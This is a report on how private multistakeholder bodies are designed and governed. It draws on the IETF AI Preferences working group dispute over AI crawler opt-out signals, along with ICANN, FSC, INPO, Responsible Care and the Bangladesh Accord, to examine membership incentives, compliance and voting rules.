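# Institutional Design of Private Multistakeholder Bodies for AI Governance

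## What is a private multistakeholder body, and when does it count as working?

A private multistakeholder body is an organisation under private law in which at least two classes of actor share authority over a common matter and no state holds the final decision. The classes are usually companies, governments, technical experts and civil society, meaning non-profit groups that claim to speak for users, affected people or public causes. Such bodies coordinate the internet's names and addresses, write the specifications behind the web and certify timber. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) recommend a similar approach for artificial intelligence (AI) as the best available option, though not an ideal one.

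A current dispute at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core technical standards, illustrates what such a body has to settle. Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to let site owners also signal how AI companies may use their pages. Publishers want to refuse both the training of models on their articles and the use of those articles to answer users' questions. Digital-rights groups object that such a broad signal would give site owners control over research, archiving and tools for disabled people. On 30 October 2026, while the group was still arguing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a signal that covers only training. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training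 Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that an Anthropic employee had written the signal and that the working group had not yet considered it.

### Who shares authority

Most later writers start from the definition in Raymond and DeNardis (2015), *Multistakeholderism*. It requires two or more classes of actor to take part in governing something they regard as a public matter, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. The four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations (UN), firms, and civil society. Any two or more will do, which gives 11 possible combinations. A treaty among states does not qualify, and neither does an industry association, because each has only one class of member.

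Raymond and DeNardis's condition on authority excludes arrangements where one party commands and the rest must obey, because those who must obey are simply being governed. It also excludes anarchy, where the parties accept no common rules. That leaves what they call polyarchy, or shared authority, in which the actors may hold similar powers, like voters with one vote each, or different ones, like a legislature and a court. Eleven combinations of actors and two ways of sharing authority make 22 possible kinds of multistakeholder body.

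Raymond and DeNardis classify individuals who act for themselves as civil society. For internet bodies, it is more useful to count technical experts separately, because engineers concerned with whether a protocol will run often want different changes to a text than campaigners concerned with whom the protocol will harm.

Many organisations call themselves multistakeholder without sharing any authority. In *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, Malcolm (2015) complains that a yes-or-no label is too crude, and that processes with little openness have adopted it for that reason. A keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), an academic research group, claims that the internet's engineers did not use the word when they founded their institutions. According to the speaker, they took it from UN summits between 2002 and 2005, when governments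 were challenging those institutions, because it made a transfer of power away from states sound like mere openness. The speaker argues that anyone can invite a lot of people, so what matters is who decides, and how. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) distinguishes "ancillary" arrangements, in which an intergovernmental organisation brings companies and campaign groups into its own process, often just to consult them, from "executive" ones, in which the mixed group does the governing itself. This report counts only executive arrangements as multistakeholder bodies.

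A body can be legally private while a state still controls its most important function. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, has been a Californian non-profit from the start, with governments as its advisers. But until October 2016 the US Department of Commerce supervised it and controlled the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com. ICANN therefore became fully private only when that supervision ended.

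### What the bodies can do

These bodies differ most in what they can do to someone who ignores them.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a useful example of a body with wide participation but no power, because it only hosts discussion. It came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005, and brings states, companies and civil society together on equal terms. It is not private, because the UN convenes it.

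The IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write voluntary standards. The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone may join its mailing lists and attend its three meetings a year, and participants speak for themselves rather than for an employer. Under its practice of rough consensus, a proposal proceeds once the group has addressed every objection, even if some objectors remain unpersuaded. The W3C has members, including companies, universities and non-profits, and publishes web standards such as XML, a format for structured data. A company that ignores either body's standards risks making a product that does not work with everyone else's, and for most of the internet's history that risk has been reason enough to conform.

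ICANN and the five regional internet registries allocate a resource. The registries are non-profits that each hand out blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network, in one part of the world. Two networks using the same address, or two owners using the same domain name, would cause confusion, so somebody has to keep a single list. Whoever keeps it has a chokepoint, meaning control over a resource that participants need. ICANN exercises its power through contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names, and a company that breaks its contract can lose the right to do so.

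The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs a certification scheme for responsible forestry. It sets the rules, independent auditors inspect forests and manufacturers against them, and those that pass may put the FSC label on wood and paper. A company that refuses to take part can still sell its timber, but not under the label or to retailers that require it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes conduct rules for US brokerage firms, examines the firms, fines them and can expel them, which shuts them out of most business with the public. It fits the definition of a private multistakeholder body poorly because it is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, and because the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The comparison includes FINRA because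 it can punish its members more severely than any of the other bodies can, and because that power rests on a statute.

### What each side wants from them

Companies join such bodies to get rules that make products work together and costs predictable, but each wants the rules to suit its own business. The deepest commercial split in the crawler dispute is between publishers and AI developers. Publishers' licensing deals now mainly cover the live use of articles in AI answers, so a training-only signal leaves out what they most want to sell. The same signal gives AI developers a single instruction that is easy to obey. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* observes that developers also have reasons to look accommodating, since they face copyright suits, pressure from regulators and proposed laws on crawling. Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR,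 told Digiday that an opt-out also concedes a principle, because it treats content as free to train on until the owner objects.

Governments want both control over public policy and expertise they lack. At the World Summit, states claimed sole authority over public policy for the internet. The European Union has since taken a more practical approach to AI. Its voluntary code of practice lets companies show that their general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to obey robots.txt and other machine-readable refusals, so European regulators rely on the robots.txt standard, which a private group maintains.

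Civil society groups say they take part on behalf of people who are absent. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, warns in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that the proposed signals would amount to a veto for site owners over journalism, archives and accessibility tools. But civil society is no more united than business. Open Future, a European non-profit, made the original proposal for the working group's vocabulary and co-edits the draft.

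These aims conflict partly because one side's success changes what the text means for the others. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes this happening at a meeting in London in July 2025. Some participants wanted a category for "inference", the use of a page by a model that has already been trained. Others feared that a preference nobody has to obey today could become a legal duty once a legislature referred to it. The editors added wording that lets people override a preference for reasons such as research, safety or accessibility, but the opponents did not change their position. Open Future thinks they overstated the danger, since the EU code gives legal weight only to signals about training. That is a fair reading of the current code, but it does not address the worry about future laws. Agreement on a voluntary standard gets harder as governments rely on it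 more, because its wording matters more.

### When a body works, and how it fails

A body works if it makes the decisions its mandate requires, if the people those decisions address follow them, and if it survives when any one group loses a dispute. Whether outsiders ought to accept its authority is a separate question, since an effective body may have no right to govern anyone.

A body's mandate determines which decisions it can be faulted for not making. The charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page requires a vocabulary of preferences, a way of attaching them to content and a method for reconciling conflicting signals. It excludes technical enforcement, so publishers who complain that the signals can't be enforced are objecting to the mandate, not to how the group has carried it out. However, the group missed its deadline, which the IETF had moved from August 2025 to August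 2026, and was still debating definitions in November 2026.

Deadlock is the inability to reach a decision that the mandate requires. In August 2025 the group's chairs wrote that they found it "difficult to see a path to consensus in the foreseeable future" on inference, and told the editors to remove the term. The rest of the draft then went to a last call, the final request for objections, which also failed. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a rule about whether AI may touch a page is like a rule about whether the Python programming language may. The editors rewrote the categories around purposes, but one of these, "AI output", covers much of what they had removed in August. By Cooper's account, the group has since come close to agreement on training and provisionally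 settled most of the definition of search, while the broad category remains contentious. The group is therefore deadlocked on one question, while the IETF as a whole continues to publish standards.

It can be surprisingly hard to measure whether people follow a decision. Digiday reports that the measurement firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days, during which the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests, only 0.15% of them for robots.txt. This is weak evidence for Digiday's conclusion that crawlers rarely check the file, because it still comes to some 1.5 million requests, or up to a thousand a day for each property, and the existing standard lets a crawler reuse its copy for a day. The companies' own documentation is better evidence. Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks* covers a letter to five firms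 from SPUR, according to which Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity all state that their AI assistants may bypass robots.txt because a human user has triggered the request. Anthropic states that its assistant honours the file.

A body is captured when one of the interests it exists to balance or restrain controls its decisions. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, accept that industry capture is a real risk. Capture is also the easiest failure to miss, because a captured body may decide on time and its members may gladly comply with rules that suit them. Such a body fails the condition about surviving a loss only if that condition is read strictly, to require that every group, including the strongest, be able to lose a dispute that matters to it.

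Springer accuses the four companies of using their collective weight to force a standard into place. This would be capture if the working group had given in, but the group has adopted nothing. The IETF's site marks the proposal, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, as unendorsed and without formal standing. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF receives more than a thousand every year.

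The companies' action is closer to exit, which means a member's departure or its move to a rival body with easier rules. The IETF has no members, so leaving it means deploying something else. The draft borrows the working group's definition of training, and many crawlers already in use could read the new signal with little change, which helps site owners. But the four companies have promised to support it by 2027 whatever the group decides, and Cooper expects that it could become the de facto standard because of their size alone. The test will come if the group settles on a different mechanism and the companies keep their own. Publishers have taken a similar step through SPUR, which has adopted a common position that any machine use of its members' content must respect their controls.

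The last way a body can fail is for a state to override it, either by replacing its decision or by taking over its function. ICANN nearly invited this in 2002, when its president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. Governments did not step in, and by the Internet Governance Project's count ICANN went through about 13 years of internal turmoil before it became stable. State pressure has since returned, with US and EU regulators claiming authority over parts of the domain name system on security grounds.

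ICANN's early years also show that age is a poor measure of whether a body works, because it survived a long period of working badly. The Kimberley Process, a scheme of governments, diamond companies and campaign groups against the trade in diamonds from war zones, is another case that is hard to judge. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism*, a critical account of the multistakeholder model, says the scheme "solved" its original problem, but puts the word in quotation marks and describes the scheme as sharply split internally. A body can even last without making decisions. The IGF has met every year since 2006, but it holds no votes, so no government or company has had to leave over losing one.

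## Why do rivals join a private body and follow its rules?

A body that makes costly rules must give members a reason to stay after they lose an argument. Competitors are especially hard to retain, because a firm that avoids the cost of a rule can undercut the firms that bear it. Joining and complying are separate decisions. A firm may refuse to join, or it may join for the label and then ignore the rules, and a measure that prevents one does not always prevent the other.

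### When membership pays

Suppose ten firms are considering a common code. Complying would cost the first firm 3 units, the second 4, and so on up to 12 for the tenth. Each firm that joins gains one unit for every member, including itself, because a label or standard is worth more when more firms use it. Firms that stay out gain nothing. If all ten join, the benefits total 100 and the costs 75, so the industry is 25 units better off than it would be without the code.

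The club collapses anyway. With ten members, each firm gains 10, so the firms with costs of 11 and 12 leave. The benefit then falls to 8, which is less than the next two firms' costs.

| Members | Benefit to each | Members' costs | Costs of the firms that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 to 12 | 11 and 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 to 10 | 9 and 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 to 8 | 7 and 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 to 6 | 5 and 6 |
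| 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 0 | none | none | none |

Now suppose that every non-member suffers a penalty of 3. The firm with the highest cost loses 2 by staying (10 minus 12) and 3 by leaving, so it stays, and so does everyone else. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. Members could also keep every firm in by paying the two with the highest costs to stay. Those two need only 3 units between them, while the other eight gain a total of 28.

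In general, a firm stays if its cost of compliance is no greater than what it gains as a member, minus what it would still gain as an outsider, plus the penalty for being outside. In symbols:

c ≤ B_in(n) − B_out(n − 1) + p

Here c is the firm's cost, B_in(n) is the benefit to each member of a club of n firms, B_out(n − 1) is the benefit the firm would still receive after leaving, and p is the penalty. A club is stable when the member with the highest cost meets this condition.

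The middle term matters a great deal when the benefit is a better reputation for the whole industry, because outsiders share it. If each of ten firms gains one unit per member, whether or not it belongs, a firm that leaves the full club loses only 1, as its benefit drops from 10 to 9. Keeping the firm with the highest cost then takes a penalty of 11. Jennifer Nash notes that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of a trade association without joining. She writes that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

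Compliance also depends on enforcement. Suppose the body catches and expels a cheating member with probability q. If outsiders gain nothing, an expelled member loses the benefit of membership and incurs the penalty, so complying is worthwhile only when c ≤ q(B_in(n) + p). In the example with a penalty of 3, the firm with the lowest compliance cost complies if the body catches at least 23% of cheats, while the firm with the highest complies only if the body catches at least 92%. If the body never expels anyone, q is zero and firms need another reason to comply.

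### Where the pressure comes from

Companies follow some rules without outside enforcement because of network effects, which make a standard more valuable as more people use it. A browser maker that departs from the common web standards drives away its own users, so nobody has to inspect or fine it. Network effects can also lock an industry into one company's product. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips, which at one point was almost indispensable for training advanced AI models although no standards body had written it. Network effects do little to enforce rules that protect third parties. A crawler that ignores a publisher's refusal can still download the page, so the IETF's AI Preferences group cannot count on the pressure that spread the IETF's other standards.

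A private body can get companies to follow rules they would gain by breaking if it controls something they need to do business. ICANN has contracts with the companies that run and sell names in generic top-level domains such as .com. These contracts bind the companies to the current rules and, on a defined range of subjects, to policies that ICANN's process adopts later. Losing the contract would end a company's business in those domains, which would almost always cost it more than complying. ICANN has much less power over country-code domains such as .de, because many of their operators have no comparable contract and deleting a whole country's domain to enforce a rule would be absurd.

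Buyer demand creates a milder penalty, the loss of sales. A single retailer that asks for the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) label can make certification worthwhile for many suppliers, so campaigners put much of their effort into retailers. In 1999, after protests by environmental groups, the US home-improvement chain Home Depot promised to favor certified wood.

With an enforceable contract, courts can hold a company to a promise it made under public pressure, even if it wants to abandon that promise once the pressure has passed, but the contract has no effect on a company that never signs.

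Insurance can give firms a financial reason to follow a private body's rules. If an insurer can see the body's inspection results and sets premiums accordingly, a firm with poor results pays more every year. Insurers can raise this penalty gradually, whereas expulsion is all or nothing and bodies hesitate to use it. The penalty works only where firms cannot do without the insurance.

The threat of state regulation is the most familiar incentive, but it is weaker than it looks because a law that burdens the whole industry falls on members and outsiders alike. A firm that leaves avoids the cost of complying with the code and still benefits if the remaining members prevent the law. The threat keeps a firm in the body only if its departure would make the law noticeably more likely, or if the state treats outsiders more harshly. The state can also make membership mandatory, as the US has done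 for the brokerage firms that FINRA oversees.

Clubs of competitors usually need one of these outside sources of pressure, partly because, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, antitrust rules often limit the penalties that firms in an industry can impose on one another. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

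### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without sanctions. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, did the most damage to its reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Only companies belonged to the association, so it was not a multistakeholder body, but it faced the same free-rider problem as any voluntary scheme.

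The association's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets and reported on its own progress once a year. The association could revoke a company's membership for persistent violations but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated, for each narrow sector and year, how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. Plants that emitted more than this counted as poor performers, so a company did not score badly simply for being large or working in a dirty part of the industry.

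Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect, but so were companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector. In the worked example, the firms with the highest costs leave first. Here, such firms had reason to join, because membership without enforcement cost little and gave them some protection against critics and lawsuits.

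Between 1990 and 1996, members' relative performance improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year. This gap is small, since firms' scores typically moved by about 0.4 from one year to the next, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test is weak because it can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore caution against asserting that the programme slowed members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up.

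Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by turning critics' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier and left them with less room to improve.

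The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies chose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The study therefore used differences in the pressure that pollution regulators put on companies, assuming that this pressure affects the decision to join but not accidents at a particular plant. It found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. This figure is probably too high, since a company under pressure over pollution may well become more careful about accidents too. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, also finds a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while much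 of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours, so a firm that learns how to prevent explosions has reason to do it even if nobody is checking.

From 2005 the programme required members to obtain certification from outside auditors, as King and Lenox had hoped, but this made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One likely reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste even if it hasn't reduced any. According to the American Chemistry Council's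 *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo such audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the programme.

### Peer review in nuclear power

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They feared that one more accident anywhere would ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the period, takes its title from this idea. INPO is an industry club, but it inspects its members closely, and its findings have consequences for them.

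The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the 66 US nuclear sites for two weeks every two years. A third of the team were INPO's own inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The others often helped, for instance by lending staff. Like the side payments in the worked example, this help lowers the cost of compliance for the firms that find it hardest.

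The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is allowed to see INPO's grades and charges less for sites that do well. A policyholder must belong to INPO or demonstrate an equivalent level of oversight, and no utility had ever tried the alternative. In practice, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO.

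Besides the insurer, companies face the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where staff had been sleeping on the job. When the company's response did not satisfy INPO, it sent more inspectors and sharper letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO normally keeps its grades secret, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, so a company that ignores INPO's criticism risks action by the NRC.

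The industry's record since then is good. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years to 2010. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO, because every utility belongs, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator and the utilities also changed a lot after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

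Nuclear power was also an unusually easy industry to organise. James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, listed the reasons in slides for a talk at Stanford University, including a single accident that changed everyone's outlook, utilities that mostly served separate regions, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. Chemical companies compete much more directly, and there are far more of them.

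New companies are now a test of how well the system works without some of these advantages. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that nine companies were in a US government pilot programme for new reactors in April, and only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. A company that has never run a reactor has not seen the savings that INPO's supporters point to, and may regard membership as more red tape. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is strong. That reasoning is risky because fear of the regulator helps keep INPO effective.

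*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, July 2026) reported that TerraPower was the first company of its kind to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It had begun building its plant in Wyoming three months earlier. A company that is about to run a reactor has more to gain from INPO's training, and more need of an insurer's approval, than start-ups that have only designs. Those start-ups may join when they reach the same stage.

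### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands do not own the factories that make their clothes, and before 2013 no binding agreement made them responsible for safety there. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that supports garment workers, Gap contributed to a draft of such an agreement but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring, with no binding commitments and no role for unions. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, brands that had shown little interest signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI.

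The disaster got the companies to sign, and a contract then bound them. Under the terms in Respect International's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2018), a dispute goes first to a steering committee, which must decide it by majority vote within 21 days. Either side may then appeal to binding arbitration, and the winner can enforce the award in the courts of the company's home country. The signatories also paid for the Accord's inspections and training, and according to a summary from the Retail Council of Canada (2018), each company's contribution was capped. A firm deciding whether to join therefore knew the most it would pay to run the scheme, though not what it might owe if it broke the agreement.

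In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause against two brands, claiming that they had not made their factories fix hazards in time or ensured that the factories could afford the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, and that the brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, before the hearing scheduled for March 2018. According to IndustriALL, one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a workers' support fund.

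That is a modest sum for a global brand, less than $14,000 a factory. The cases also took well over a year, and IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges that unpaid lawyers made the settlements possible. Because both brands settled, no tribunal ruled on how much the Accord required of them. Even so, a company paid because a private agreement obliged it to, which no member of Responsible Care had to do in that programme's first decade.

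### When an easier scheme competes

Companies that disliked the Accord soon had an alternative. In July 2013, Gap, Walmart and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no union as a party. Joining a rival scheme is more attractive than just refusing to join the Accord, because a company can still tell its customers that it belongs to a safety programme.

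The FSC has faced such competition for most of its existence. Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded it in 1993. The US paper industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative the following year, and in 1999 European forest owners set up what is now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). Environmental groups have long considered both more lenient with landowners than the FSC, for example on clear-cutting.

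In the worked example, a rival scheme with an easier label can break up the strict club. Suppose that the penalty of 3 consists of sales that a firm loses when it has no label. If buyers accept the easier label as a full substitute, a firm can leave the strict scheme without losing those sales. The penalty falls to zero and the strict club unravels as before, although its own rules and benefits have not changed. The club also collapses if buyers accept the easier label only in part, as long as that label recovers more than 1 of the 3 units and so leaves a penalty below 2.

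Real markets are less fragile than this because buyers differ. Some insist on the FSC label, so the producers who supply them have reason to stay, and a strict scheme is more likely to shrink to a loyal core than to vanish. Whether it keeps other producers depends on buyers continuing to tell the labels apart. The US Green Building Council, whose LEED system rates buildings for environmental quality, at first gave credit for certified wood only if it carried the FSC label. In 2016 it opened a way for wood from rival schemes to count as well, which made choosing them less of a disadvantage.

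A strict scheme under this kind of pressure may loosen its rules to keep its members. Competition can also make a more lenient scheme stricter. Campaigners attacked the Sustainable Forestry Initiative for letting the industry assess itself, and it later brought in outside auditors and a board separate from the trade association. How far the more lenient scheme has to tighten depends on whether anyone with power over its members compares the rules. In nuclear power the insurer does, since a utility that left INPO would have to prove that its new oversight was just as good. Shoppers buying wood see two similar labels and don't compare the rules behind them.

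## How does a body decide when its members disagree?

A company that dislikes a proposed rule can try to block it before considering leaving the body. Its chances depend on the body's decision rule, which sets whose agreement a proposal needs and what happens if some of them refuse. When a minority can block proposals more easily, members less often face rules they can't accept, but the body gets less done.

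### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no members, so it has no list of people entitled to vote. Instead, the chair of each working group judges whether the group has reached rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a chair should make that judgment. The IETF published the document as guidance rather than binding procedure, and Resnick concedes that many groups were not working this way.

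A chair learns little by asking whether everyone agrees with a proposal, because some engineers will always prefer a different design. Under Resnick's approach, the chair asks whether anyone cannot live with it, and why. After discussing the reasons, the group may accept an objection and change the text, or persuade the objector that it is a matter of taste. If it does neither, the chair has to decide whether the group has understood the objection and has a good reason to go ahead anyway. Suppose an engineer complains that a protocol is needlessly complicated. Others reply that they already have working code for something very similar, and that a simpler but untested design might not work with existing equipment. The engineer is right about the complexity, but the group has given its reason for accepting it, so the chair can declare rough consensus, though the chair must still explain the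 decision to the engineer.

An unanswered objection blocks a proposal, however few people raise it. In one of Resnick's examples, 100 participants support a protocol and a handful warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, five of six experts agree on a well-understood algorithm, and the sixth recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to write in favour of a different one. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no answer. The chair may then find rough consensus for the algorithm backed by five people over the one backed by more than 100, so a company gains nothing by having its staff flood the mailing list.

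Groups often hum for or against an idea to learn roughly which side the room favors without counting heads. Resnick treats humming as a way to choose where the discussion should start. He also rejects bargains in which two camps each stop objecting to the other's proposal, because the problems with both proposals then end up in the standard. Legislatures settle many of their conflicts through this kind of deal.

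An objector who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal, normally within two months. A technical error is always a valid ground. The appeal goes to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and last to the Internet Architecture Board. A committee of ten randomly chosen contributors picks the members of the steering group and the architecture board (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). Resnick admits, though, that an appeals body would find a case like the one with the 100 recruits extremely hard to sort out.

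The method suits disputes that have a technical answer, such as whether a protocol congests a network, which engineers can test. Testing can't settle whether a publisher should be able to stop an AI assistant from summarising its articles. Each side in that dispute may understand the other's objection and still reject it, so a chair who declares the objection answered is choosing which side wins.

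### Chamber voting at the Forest Stewardship Council

The FSC does vote, and it fixes each interest's share of the vote in advance. Under its current statutes (*Statuts*, 2026), the General Assembly has economic, environmental and social chambers. Each has a third of the vote, however many members it has, so a new member only dilutes the votes of others in the same chamber. Each chamber splits its vote equally between members from the global North and members from the global South. In each of the six resulting sub-chambers, individuals together hold at most 10% of the vote, and organisations hold the rest.

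The FSC's General Assembly first tries to reach consensus, which *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025) defines as the absence of sustained opposition. A motion that goes to a vote needs a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of the vote overall. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must also take part. Abstentions count towards this quorum but not towards the result. A chamber can't block a motion by staying away, because the FSC then holds a second ballot, by post or online, with no quorum.

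Suppose a body's 1,000 members are divided into an economic chamber of 520, an environmental chamber of 280 and a social chamber of 200. All of them vote on two motions, one to require stricter tracking of certified wood and the other to loosen the rules on logging.

| Chamber | Members | For stricter tracking | For looser logging rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 520 | 208 (40%) | 468 (90%) |
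| Environmental | 280 | 252 (90%) | 56 (20%) |
| Social | 200 | 180 (90%) | 40 (20%) |
| Total, one member, one vote | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 564 (56%) |
| Total, each chamber worth a third | | 73% | 43% |

Both motions would pass by a simple majority of members, but both fail under the FSC's rules. The tracking motion easily clears the two-thirds threshold but lacks a majority in the economic chamber, while the logging motion loses in the other two chambers and overall. The next table shows which groups could block a motion by voting unanimously against it, even if everyone else voted for it.

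| Members voting against | Share of members | Share of chamber-weighted vote | Can block under one member, one vote? | Can block under the FSC's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 520 economic | 52% | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| All 480 environmental and social | 48% | 67% | No | Yes |
| All 200 social | 20% | 33% | No | Yes |
| 35% of each chamber (350) | 35% | 35% | No | Yes |
| 60 social members from the South | 6% | 17% | No | Yes |

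With one member, one vote, the economic members can pass or block any motion by themselves. Under the FSC's rules, the 60 Southern members of the social chamber hold half of its vote, so if they all oppose a motion, it gets at most 50% there, which is not a majority. If 20 of the 60 are organisations and 40 are individuals, each organisation's vote counts 18 times as much as an individual's.

Actual votes have followed this pattern. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* analyses the assembly that met in Bali in October 2022. Earthsight is a campaign group that has accused the FSC of certifying illegal timber, so its account is hostile. A motion to make the tracing of certified wood mandatory won 74% of the overall vote and 90% of the environmental chamber. It failed because 54% of the economic chamber opposed it, although those opponents held only 18%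 of the total vote. A motion to stop firms from advertising an FSC certificate unless they handled some FSC wood won 69% overall, but failed because 74% of the economic chamber voted against it.

The social and environmental chambers have also blocked motions, though Earthsight calls these results industry vetoes. Earthsight reports that the two chambers rejected a motion to let the FSC expel members for denigrating it, which had 73% support in the economic chamber. Members also sometimes vote against their usual allies. The FSC had long refused to certify plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994. In Bali, all three chambers voted to move that date to 2020, with 90% support in the environmental chamber. Supporters hoped that readmitting the companies responsible would make them compensate the communities they had harmed. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the change,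 calling it a huge risk to the label's reputation.

A blocked idea can return in a weaker form. At its next assembly, in Panama, the FSC passed a motion, originally about false claims, for a "roadmap" for a digital system to check volumes of certified wood (FSC, 2025). The roadmap commits the FSC to planning such a system, whereas the 2022 motion would have made tracing compulsory.

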